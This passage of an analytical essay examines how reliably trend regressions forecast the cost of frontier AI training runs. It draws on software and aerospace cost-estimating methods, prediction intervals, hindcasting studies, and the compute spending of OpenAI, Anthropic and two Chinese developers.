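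Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, or by a factor of 4.2 a year, while cost grew 250-fold, or by a factor of almost 3 a year. The same relation implies that computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.49 for chips.

Dividing compute growth by price-performance growth works less well for the 2024 study. Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of compute growth for notable and frontier models. The study assumed that price-performance grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 1.38 times, a year. Together, these figures imply that cost grew 2.9 to 3.6 times a year, but the regression estimate was 2.4. Matching that estimate would require computation per dollar to grow 1.7 to 2.1 times a year. Some of the discrepancy probably comes from comparing different sets of models, and some from quantities that the short formula treats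 as constant.

The 1.38 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts the same kind of measure, notes that modern training typically uses lower precision and runs faster. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, models before 2019 typically trained in 32-bit format. The switch to 16 bits gave developers more operations per dollar than the 32-bit trend shows. Nvidia's K80 of 2014 performed 8 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $5,000, while the A100 of 2020 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and cost $15,000. Performance per dollar therefore rose 13-fold in five and a half years, or about 1.6 times a year.

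The newer figure of 1.49 similarly misses the speed gained by using fewer bits per operation. Epoch AI bases it on Total Processing Performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit format therefore scores the same in both. But Epoch AI's compute figures count either an 8-bit or a 16-bit operation as one FLOP. If developers moved from 16 to 8 bits over four years and got the full doubling in speed, computation per dollar would grow an extra 19 percent a year, and costs would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year instead of 3.4.

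**Utilization.** Better software can get more computation out of the same chips. If utilization rose from 30 to 50 percent over five years, the bottom to the top of its usual range, computation per chip would increase by about 11 percent a year. Costs would then grow about 3.0 times a year. If utilization fell, which could happen as clusters become larger and harder to coordinate, costs would grow faster.

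Buying more chips raises computation and cost together, so it doesn't distort the calculation, but using each chip for longer can. A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much on the amortized measure, while its acquisition cost stays the same. Cottier and colleagues divided the 2.4-fold yearly growth in amortized cost by a 1.2-fold yearly growth in training time, which suggested that acquisition costs should double every year. Their regression gave 2.5-fold growth instead, a difference they attributed to the two analyses including different models. Using a separate dataset, Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while their computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year.

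The periods don't match either. The 5-fold growth in compute goes back to 2020, but the 1.49 goes back only to 2023. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. This measure is also an average over all AI chips sold in a quarter, whereas a training run often uses chips bought a year or more before. With so many possible adjustments, the agreement between 3.4 and 3.5 is weak evidence, and it is no evidence if Epoch AI obtained the 3.5 by the same division.

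### Date and cost drivers

Engineers have forecast costs with regressions for decades, but they seldom use the date as the main variable. In software, the classic example is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 from data on 63 projects. Its basic version is

Effort = a × size^b

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. For small teams working on familiar problems, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. For software under tight constraints, such as a flight control system, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.20, so a program ten times as long takes about 16 times the effort. More detailed versions multiply the result by ratings for factors such as required reliability and programmer ability.

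Aerospace estimators use similar equations, called parametric models. The RAND Corporation's DAPCA model, for instance, calculates the engineering hours for a new aircraft from its empty weight, its top speed and the number to be built.

Taking logarithms of the COCOMO equation gives a straight line, log(effort) = log a + b × log(size), so the mathematics is the same as in the training-cost regression. Unlike the variable in that regression, size is a cost driver. More code takes more work to write, and a manager who halves the planned size of a program can calculate roughly how much that will save.

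The date supports no such calculation. A developer that postpones a planned run by a year doesn't pay 2.4 times as much for it. It pays less, because chips improve in the meantime. Costs rise from year to year because developers decide to train with much more computation, and the date stands in for those decisions and for the money and competition behind them. A regression with both variables would separate the two effects:

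log₁₀(cost) = a + c × log₁₀(FLOP) + d × date + error

Here *c* should be close to 1, because twice the computation on the same chips costs about twice as much. The coefficient on the date, *d*, should be negative, because it now measures how quickly a given amount of computation gets cheaper.

Cottier and colleagues use cost drivers, such as chip-hours and chip prices, only to estimate past costs. Using the drivers in the forecast as well would let an analyst change one assumption, such as the price of chips, and see the effect on the total.

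Parametric models also have weaknesses. The coefficient on size measures a causal effect only if the equation includes every important variable that changes with size. Coefficients also go out of date. Boehm and his colleagues had to recalibrate theirs for COCOMO II in 2000 because the way people wrote software had changed. Above all, the forecaster has to know the drivers in advance. An aircraft designer has a target weight before construction starts, but outsiders don't know how much computation a developer will use for a model three years from now. They usually forecast it by extrapolating the growth of training compute, which is another regression on date.

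## How error grows beyond the data

An extrapolation compounds any error in the growth rate. If costs grow by a factor of *h* a year and the forecaster uses *g*, then after *t* years the forecast is wrong by a factor of (g/h)^t, even if the starting cost was right. Cottier and colleagues start from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, which is 3.8 years before January 2027. The table extends the same calculation to later dates, using their central estimate, both ends of their 90 percent interval, and Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5 times a year. Only the $1.1 billion for 2027 corresponds to a published forecast, and the other figures are only calculations from these rates.

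| Growth per year | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $0.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.14 trillion |
| 2.4 times | $1.1 billion | $15 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2.9 times | $2.3 billion | $56 billion | $11 trillion |
| 3.5 times | $4.7 billion | $200 billion | $105 trillion |

Cost forecasts based on the two ends of the interval, 2.0 and 2.9 times a year, differ by a factor of 4 in 2027, 12 in 2030 and 80 in 2035. If costs multiplied by 3.5 each year, one training run in 2035 would cost roughly what the world economy now produces in a year.

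The assumed growth rate affects forecast dates less than forecast costs. Costs starting at $40 million pass $1 billion in November 2027 if they double every year, in November 2026 if they grow 2.4 times a year, and in March 2026 if they grow 2.9 times a year. A forecast of "a billion dollars within a year of late 2026" is therefore about as precise as one of "between $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion in January 2027", although the first sounds more precise.

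The interval also excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and period. In a 2023 report, Epoch AI found that costs for large-scale systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, a training run that cost as much as GPT-4's would rise to only $240 million by 2027. The 2027 forecasts based on growth of 1.6 and 3.5 times a year differ by a factor of almost 20, while the ends of the statistical interval differ by a factor of 4.

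The starting cost is also uncertain. The 90 percent range for GPT-4's cost runs from about $12 million to $160 million, and an error in that estimate multiplies every later forecast by the same factor. This error stays larger than the slope error until early 2030. If the two errors are independent, together they give a 90 percent range of roughly $250 million to $5 billion for the start of 2027.

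### The range for a single model

Someone who wants to know what one particular model will cost needs a prediction interval, which allows for the distance between individual models and the line as well as for error in the line itself. Its half-width is

t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here *s* is the residual scatter, the typical vertical distance between a model and the line, in orders of magnitude. The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter, which more data does not reduce. The 1/n term represents uncertainty about the height of the line, which shrinks as the number of models *n* grows.

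The last term comes from uncertainty in the slope. Here x₀ is the date of the forecast, x̄ is the average date of the models in the fit, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of their dates from that average. The fitted line pivots around the average date, so an error in its slope changes the forecast little near that date and more farther away. The multiplier t* reflects the confidence level and is 1.685 for a 90 percent interval with 41 models.

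The study's chart of acquisition costs shows an interval for the mean only, but the prediction interval can be worked out from the published statistics. In a straight-line fit with slope *b*,

s = b × √(Sxx/(n − 2)) × √((1 − R²)/R²)

The slope is 0.38 and R-squared is 0.58. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) lists publication dates from a later edition of the data. The dates up to the end of 2023 average to mid-2020, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 years. Together, these figures imply a scatter around the trend of about 0.85 orders of magnitude, or a factor of seven. This is approximate because the later edition doesn't contain exactly the same 41 models.

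| Date | 90% range for the fitted line | 90% range for one top-ten model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.7 times either way | 28 times either way |
| Start of 2024 | 2.4 times | 30 times |
| Start of 2027 | 4 times | 36 times |
| Start of 2030 | 7 times | 47 times |
| Start of 2035 | 19 times | 84 times |

The trend line's range in 2027 is wider than the factor of about 2 that comes from compounding the slope error from GPT-4. That calculation treats the cost in March 2023 as known, whereas the line pivots in mid-2020, so its slope error compounds over six and a half years.

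The range for a single model is very wide even in the middle of the data. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the cost of the typical frontier model rises from about $2 million in March 2023 to about $56 million in January 2027. Dividing and multiplying that by 36 gives a range from $1.6 million to $2 billion. The billion-dollar forecast is near the top of this range. By the same formula, about one top-ten model in twelve would cost that much.

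The line also gives the median cost rather than the mean. If errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a scatter of 0.85, the mean cost in dollars is nearly seven times the median, because a few very expensive models account for most of the total. Multiplying the line's value by the number of models would therefore greatly underestimate the total cost of the whole frontier.

### The typical model and the record-holder

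Cottier and colleagues want to forecast the cost of the largest training run, so they start their projection from GPT-4's cost instead of from the trend line. This raises the 2027 forecast from $56 million to $1.1 billion.

A gap of that size is about what chance would produce. The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a scatter of 0.85, that is 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20, and GPT-4 was about 20 times above the line. The calculation is rough, since the ten largest models at any date came out over several years, so the match is closer than we should expect. But it shows that GPT-4 could be an ordinary record, and that a future record might be a similar distance above the line.

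That distance could also change. Suppose the scatter grew from 0.85 to 1.0 over four years because a few companies raised far more money than the rest. The most expensive of ten models would then be at 35 times the trend-line cost instead of 20 times, and record costs would grow about 2.7 times a year while the typical model's cost still grew 2.4 times. Growth rates were similar for the top 3 and top 20 models, which is some evidence that no such change happened up to 2023.

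Picking the highest of many uncertain estimates also introduces a bias, because a model is more likely to top the list if its cost has been overestimated. Given the study's error range for a single cost and the scatter calculated above, the expected overestimate for a model as far above the line as GPT-4 is about a factor of 1.6. Secrecy could have the opposite effect, since the true record would be higher than the known one if an undisclosed model cost more than GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues suspect that their cost estimates are too low, because cloud prices and press reports both point to higher figures, and they say the billion-dollar run may come sooner.

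Analysts could avoid mixing the two quantities by fitting a line to the records alone. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts them as a running maximum, which rises when a model costs more than any before it and otherwise stays flat. Such a series has few independent points, and its growth rate depends on when the analyst stops. Measuring on the day of a new record always gives a higher rate than measuring just before the next one. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record on Epoch AI's list rose from $40 million to $500 million, or about 3 times a year. With data to July 2026, Poleg puts the increase since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold, which is 2 times a year over the longer period.

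### What the formula assumes

The prediction interval widens slowly because the formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line. Even a slight bend can cause large errors in later years. Suppose growth starts at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year in March 2023 and the growth rate then falls by a tenth every year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would reach about $0.6 billion at the start of 2027, which is hard to tell apart from the straight line's $1.1 billion given the uncertainty in the data. By 2035 it would reach $15 billion, compared with $1.2 trillion on the straight line. A bend that small could easily go undetected in eight years of cost data with a scatter of 0.85.

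The interval for the slope also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because the TPU cost estimates share a method. A boom in AI investment also raises the costs of many models for several years in a row. When errors are correlated in these ways, 41 models carry less information than 41 independent observations. If they carried only as much as 15, the interval would widen from about 2.0–2.9 to about 1.7–3.4.

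Finally, the formula has no term for a structural break, such as a shortage of power or money that stops developers from continuing as before. It accounts only for uncertainty about the past trend, so more data from before a break would narrow the interval without improving the forecast.

### Costs as a random walk

A different approach is to measure how wrong extrapolations have been in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for technologies whose costs fell over time. They compared two ways of adding randomness to an exponential trend. In both equations, *y* is the natural logarithm of cost and μ is the average yearly change, called the drift:

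Regression on time: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In the regression, the error e(t) affects only one year. If a shortage makes a product 30 percent more expensive than the trend, the forecast for later years stays on the old trend line. In the random walk, the shock n(t) becomes part of the level from which the next year starts, so the forecast for every later year rises by 30 percent. Because these shocks accumulate, forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

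The random-walk forecast takes the latest cost and adds the drift for each year ahead. The billion-dollar forecast does the same, starting from GPT-4. It doesn't pull later records back towards the trend line, even though its growth rate comes from a regression in which deviations from that line are temporary.

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond derive this expected squared error, measured in units of K², the estimated variance of the yearly changes:

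(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast horizon. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with more data. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data series. The fraction in front corrects for estimating the volatility from a short series. It doubles the squared error with five yearly changes and adds about 7 percent with 30.

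There are too few training-cost records to estimate K well, but the technologies in the study give an idea of its size. For transistors, hard disks and DRAM memory chips, K was between 0.24 and 0.38. If K is 0.3 and average growth is 2.4 times a year, growth would be between 1.8 and 3.2 times in about two years out of three. With eight past changes and errors that follow the model's distribution, the 90 percent range for a forecast made from GPT-4's cost would be a factor of 3.8 either way at the start of 2027, or $0.3 billion to $4.3 billion. The factor would be 7.5 in 2030 and 22 in 2035.

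DNA sequencing may be the better comparison, since its cost fell almost as fast as training costs have risen. Its K was 0.83, which would widen the 2027 range to a factor of about 40 either way. Across the sample, costs that changed faster were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond offer two guesses as to why, but the cause has not been established.

### Testing the forecasts on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested whether real technologies behave like random walks, as the formula assumes, by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only the data available before them. They took cost histories for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer hardware and beer. For every possible starting year, they used the six most recent years of data to forecast the cost in each following year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This produced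 6,391 forecast errors, which they could pool because the formula puts technologies with different volatilities on one scale.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Changes in neighbouring years tended to be similar, so errors built up faster than they would have with independent shocks. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, shared by all 53 technologies, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. The same correction would raise the factor in the training-cost example from 3.8 to between 5 and 6, although their formula for the correction is only approximate for such short series.

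Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. If growth rates had shifted often, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. Some of the series did have structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed signs of bias, with costs falling somewhat more slowly than the trend had implied.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies is one limit on what their study can show about training budgets. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that hadn't improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement on each technology's full history, which a forecaster working partway through that history wouldn't have had. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was therefore more likely to be missing from the test.

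The more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond forecast unit costs, such as dollars per watt of solar capacity. The AI equivalent is the price per unit of computation. A training run's cost is that price multiplied by the amount of computation developers decide to use, and the total rises because that amount grows. The total therefore behaves more like a quantity produced than a unit cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond report that production seems more likely than cost to stray from exponential growth, and that they have no good error estimates for production.

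The study extended the growth trend of solar energy and projected that it would supply a fifth of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but solar power remains far below that. Yet solar panels were among the technologies whose prices the method predicted well enough for the study to include a full forecast to 2030. For AI, the study supports forecasts of the price of computation more than forecasts of what developers will spend on it.

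A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts of unit costs based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production forecasts used Wright's law, under which unit costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles, and they were only slightly more accurate. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. These results are for unit costs and don't carry over to total training costs, which depend directly on the amount of computation.

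### Extrapolation as a baseline

Instead of extrapolating a trend, forecasters can ask people who know the industry. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods, but they point out that experts can share the same information, follow each other, or have a stake in the answer. Forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. An extrapolation can be just as wrong, but anyone can repeat it, and the method's past errors give some idea of how far to trust it.

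A trend also shows how unusual a claim is. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 gives about $190 million for the end of 2024. Amodei's forecast was therefore about five times the trend, and one could ask him what had changed since 2023 to raise costs that much.

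GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* uses a military satellite program to warn against optimistic technical assumptions. In 2004, the office responsible for AEHF, a new American communications satellite, estimated its cost at $6 billion, assuming ten times the capacity of the previous satellite at half the cost and weight. An independent group of estimators put the cost at $8.7 billion after finding that designers of earlier satellites had either reduced weight or increased capacity, but never both at once. However, the group based its estimate on weight, which plausibly affects cost, rather than on the date.

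The trend is not necessarily the best available forecast. Farmer and Lafond call their own method a benchmark and expect forecasts that use more information to beat it. For training costs, the trend is most useful as a baseline over the next two or three years, because developers have already ordered much of the hardware for that period. Cottier and colleagues look about as far ahead. Costs had grown exponentially for eight years, and they think this growth is unlikely to stall in the next few.

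### What cost-estimating manuals permit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for the U.S. Congress, addresses this problem in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The chapter on methods tells estimators to apply an equation only to new programs whose characteristics fall within the range of the data behind it, or at least not far outside that range.

One example is an equation for the cost of setting up a site with computer workstations:

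Cost = $82,800 + $26,500 × number of workstations

GAO's example cost equation is based on data from 11 sites with 7 to 47 workstations. It gives a cost of $1,142,800 for 40 workstations. GAO considers the equation inappropriate for 2 workstations or for 200, and notes that it gives a cost of $82,800 for a site with no workstations, even though there would be no work to do. GAO also rules out using data from software programs of 10,000 to 250,000 lines of code to make an estimate for a program of a million lines, four times the largest in the data.

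By that standard, the billion-dollar forecast is far outside the data. A billion dollars is 25 times GPT-4's cost, and if training compute kept growing 5 times a year, the largest run at the start of 2027 would use about 450 times GPT-4's computation. The step looks smaller in time, since the models in the fit span a little over eight years and January 2027 is three years beyond the last of them. It makes more sense to apply the rule to physical quantities than to dates, because the date of a forecast is always outside the data and a strict reading would forbid time trends altogether. That means asking whether a cluster hundreds of times more powerful would still have the same networking costs, failure rates and electricity prices per chip.

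GAO also treats extrapolation from actual costs as a separate method. It suits follow-on units of the same item made in much the same way, like the next batch of an aircraft already in production. If the design or production process changes, the estimator should adjust carefully or choose another method. Frontier developers change the model, the chips and the training method from one generation to the next, so the method suits their runs poorly. It might suit the final run for a model that closely follows its predecessor on the same hardware.

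The calculation from GPT-4 looks more like what estimators call an analogy, which scales the cost of one existing system. The manual's example is a jet engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust that cost $5.2 million. If cost is proportional to thrust, an engine with 16,000 pounds would cost $6.9 million. GAO accepts analogies early in a program, when little data exists, but warns that they depend on a single data point and that the scaling factor needs an engineering reason. Here the single data point is GPT-4, and the scaling factor, 2.4 to the power of 3.8, reflects what developers chose to spend and has no engineering reason behind it.

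The manual allows estimators to extend an equation beyond its data. It recommends expert opinion as a cross-check when they go well past the equation's range, and it tells them to report the statistics alongside the result. It also tells them to test an equation on data not used to fit it. Cottier and colleagues varied their assumptions and their selection of models, but they held no models back for such a test. Analysts can now run one on models released since December 2023, to the extent that they can estimate what those models cost.

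## Spending that the final training run leaves out

The trend line tracks the cost of final training runs, which are now a small part of what developers spend on computing. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for about a tenth of that. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. Even an accurate forecast of final-run costs could therefore leave out most of what developers spend on computing.

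### Experiments behind a single model

Cottier and colleagues allowed for this work by multiplying the computation of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90 percent range of 1.2 to 4. This raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million for the final run to $90 million for the whole development. They derived the factor from four pieces of evidence, all from 2022 or earlier.

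| Evidence | What it covers | Total compute relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Final run and smaller versions only | 1.14 times |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | One part experiments to two parts training | 1.5 times |
| OPT-175B | The developers' own estimate of total cost | About 2 times |
| BLOOM | Smaller models took 63 percent of the computation | 2.7 times |

The GPT-3 figure is a minimum because it omits failed runs and other experiments. Meta's ratio is also an underestimate, since its training figure includes some tuning and retraining. No value in the table reaches 4, the upper end chosen by Cottier and colleagues because a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

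The study gets a multiplier of 2.7 for BLOOM by treating the smaller models as preliminary work, but BigScience released those models too. If their training runs also count as final runs, the multiplier drops well below that. Company-wide estimates count every released model, so they are hard to compare with the multiplier.

With a multiplier of 2.2, the final run accounts for 45 percent of the computation used to develop a model. Even with a multiplier of 4, its share is 25 percent, well above the tenth estimated for OpenAI.

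### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The $5 billion figure comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion as one year's share of research computing costs, which were amortized over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so OpenAI would have incurred $2 billion in research computing costs during 2024. A four-year period would make that $4 billion and raise the total to $7 billion. OpenAI owned little hardware and paid cloud companies for its computing, so these sums are comparable with estimates of final runs that use cloud prices.

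Epoch AI compared this spending with the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The period starts a few months late because a model comes out some time after its training. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive of them. Epoch AI knew more about its cluster than about its operation count, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. It estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give

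63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the final runs made up 9.6 percent of the $5 billion spent on research compute, they cost about $480 million in total. One model therefore accounts for about four-fifths of their cost, and without it the share would have been around 2 percent. A developer that starts a very large run every second year will have a high share one year and a low share the next, even if it doesn't change how it works. The assumption about amortization matters less, since raising research compute to $7 billion would only lower the share to 7 percent.

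### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, again allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
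|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They converted each model's FLOP to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They didn't know the chips' utilization or the price, so they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, the same method of repeated random draws that produced the error ranges for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Across 50,000 draws, utilization was mostly between 15 and 35 percent for pre-training (the main stage of training on large amounts of text), and prices were mostly between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour.

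Each draw used the same utilization and the same price for every model. If the true price was as high as $3 for one model, it was probably high for all of that company's models. Drawing a separate price for each model would have let high and low values cancel out, making the total look more certain than it was.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose computation the company did not disclose. Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is a lower bound because the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo.

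The spending totals are also uncertain. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If that period is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the final runs' share was below 22.6 percent. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which is most of the $216 million that Denain and Wu use for a full year. Spending was rising so steeply that a delay of two quarters instead of one could change Z.ai's share considerably. Z.ai's total also covers only computing it bought from other companies, and including the hardware it owned would lower the share.

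All three percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' shares of computation are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix a failed job or prepare the next one. If final runs take 10 percent of the money at 40 percent utilization and everything else runs at 20 percent, the final runs perform about 18 percent of the operations.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. These companies can read what others publish, train on the output of a stronger model, or just learn that something is possible. MiniMax used a higher share of its research compute for final runs, which fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, its AI model. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and data from three companies, with wide error ranges,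 can't show whether followers need fewer experiments. The results support the narrower finding that final runs took a minority of research compute at companies of very different sizes.

### A year's spending and a model's development

Final runs made up 45 percent of the computation behind one model in the GPT-4 era and 10 percent of everything a company spent in 2024, so the two figures don't show that their share fell. A company's yearly spending also covers models it will release later, models it will abandon and research that may never lead to a product.

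Growth in costs alone can create much of the gap. Suppose each model takes 2.2 times the computation of its final run, all the experiments happen in the year before that run, and each year's model costs three times as much as the last. In a year when the final run costs $100 million, the company also spends $360 million on experiments for next year's $300 million run. The final run is then 22 percent of that year's spending, but 45 percent of its own model's cost. If costs stopped growing, the yearly share would rise to 45 percent.

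The remaining gap between 22 and 10 percent could come from a real increase in exploration. Developers have good reason to experiment more as runs become more expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who argues that a developer should make sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a long pre-training run. A failed experiment at one percent of full scale costs far less than a failed final run. But the available figures don't show how the share has changed at any one company, since nobody has measured it the same way for two different years.

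### Anthropic's accounts

The best company data so far come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure almost quadrupled in a year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
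| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

The bottom row is Tom's Hardware's estimate, roughly what remains of the compute bill after subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost ($640 million in 2026). It still includes both research and internal use, such as Anthropic staff writing code with Claude. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips, so even its own split between research and customers depends on an allocation rule.

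None of these figures is the cost of a training run. If Anthropic spent 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the $5.93 billion on final runs, the same range as the three companies above, the total would be $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion for all the models it released in half a year. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the reported figures don't show Anthropic's actual share.

Anthropic records these costs as the capacity becomes available, so the totals exclude most of the roughly $895 billion it has committed to future computing and leases. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in early 2026 largely reflect what it expected in late 2024 and early 2025.

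An amended filing in November extended the figures to September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from the same period in 2025. That implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion, with $9.8 billion of the 2026 total in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Epoch AI, relying on reporting in The Information, had estimated $6.8 billion for all of 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, slightly more than in the third, so the estimate looks consistent with the filing.

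### Growth of company spending

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI started from a larger base. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips and notes that Anthropic had significantly less computing capacity at the end of 2025.

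Different accounting makes the two companies harder to compare. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to both developers' models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from those sales and pays for the computing behind them. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. These sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some of Anthropic's faster growth may therefore come from a cost that OpenAI's accounts left out.

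Higher prices may also explain some of the increase in spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes how demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher rates than in its long-term contracts. Spending can then rise faster than the amount of computing it pays for.

Whether final runs are becoming a smaller share of research compute spending depends on which trend in run costs is correct. Suppose OpenAI's final runs took 10 percent of its research compute spending in 2024, and that this spending tripled each year, as its total spending did. If the cost of final runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, their share would fall to about 6 percent by 2026. If it grew by a factor of 3.5, Epoch AI's newer estimate, their share would rise to about 14 percent. OpenAI's research compute spending may also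 have grown more slowly than its total spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025, 1.8 times the 2024 figure.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. It was better at tasks such as coding and search, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less computation to train. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much computation as the one before.

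The explanation is post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to make much better use of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at problems and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

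To illustrate the saving, Epoch AI keeps post-training at $2 million and reduces pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, which lowers the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The $200 million is only a round number for the example. In a footnote, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time and the data. Each experiment on a larger model takes more computing, and suitable practice problems take time to create. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. So OpenAI spent more on experiments and less on the final run, and its total spending rose.

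Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at one percent of pre-training computation would match it within eight months. After that, further growth in post-training would raise the cost of the whole run almost in proportion. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5.

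The most expensive models are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest models grew fivefold each year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. A trend fitted to the largest runs can therefore keep rising while the leading models need little more compute than before.

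### Where a run begins and ends

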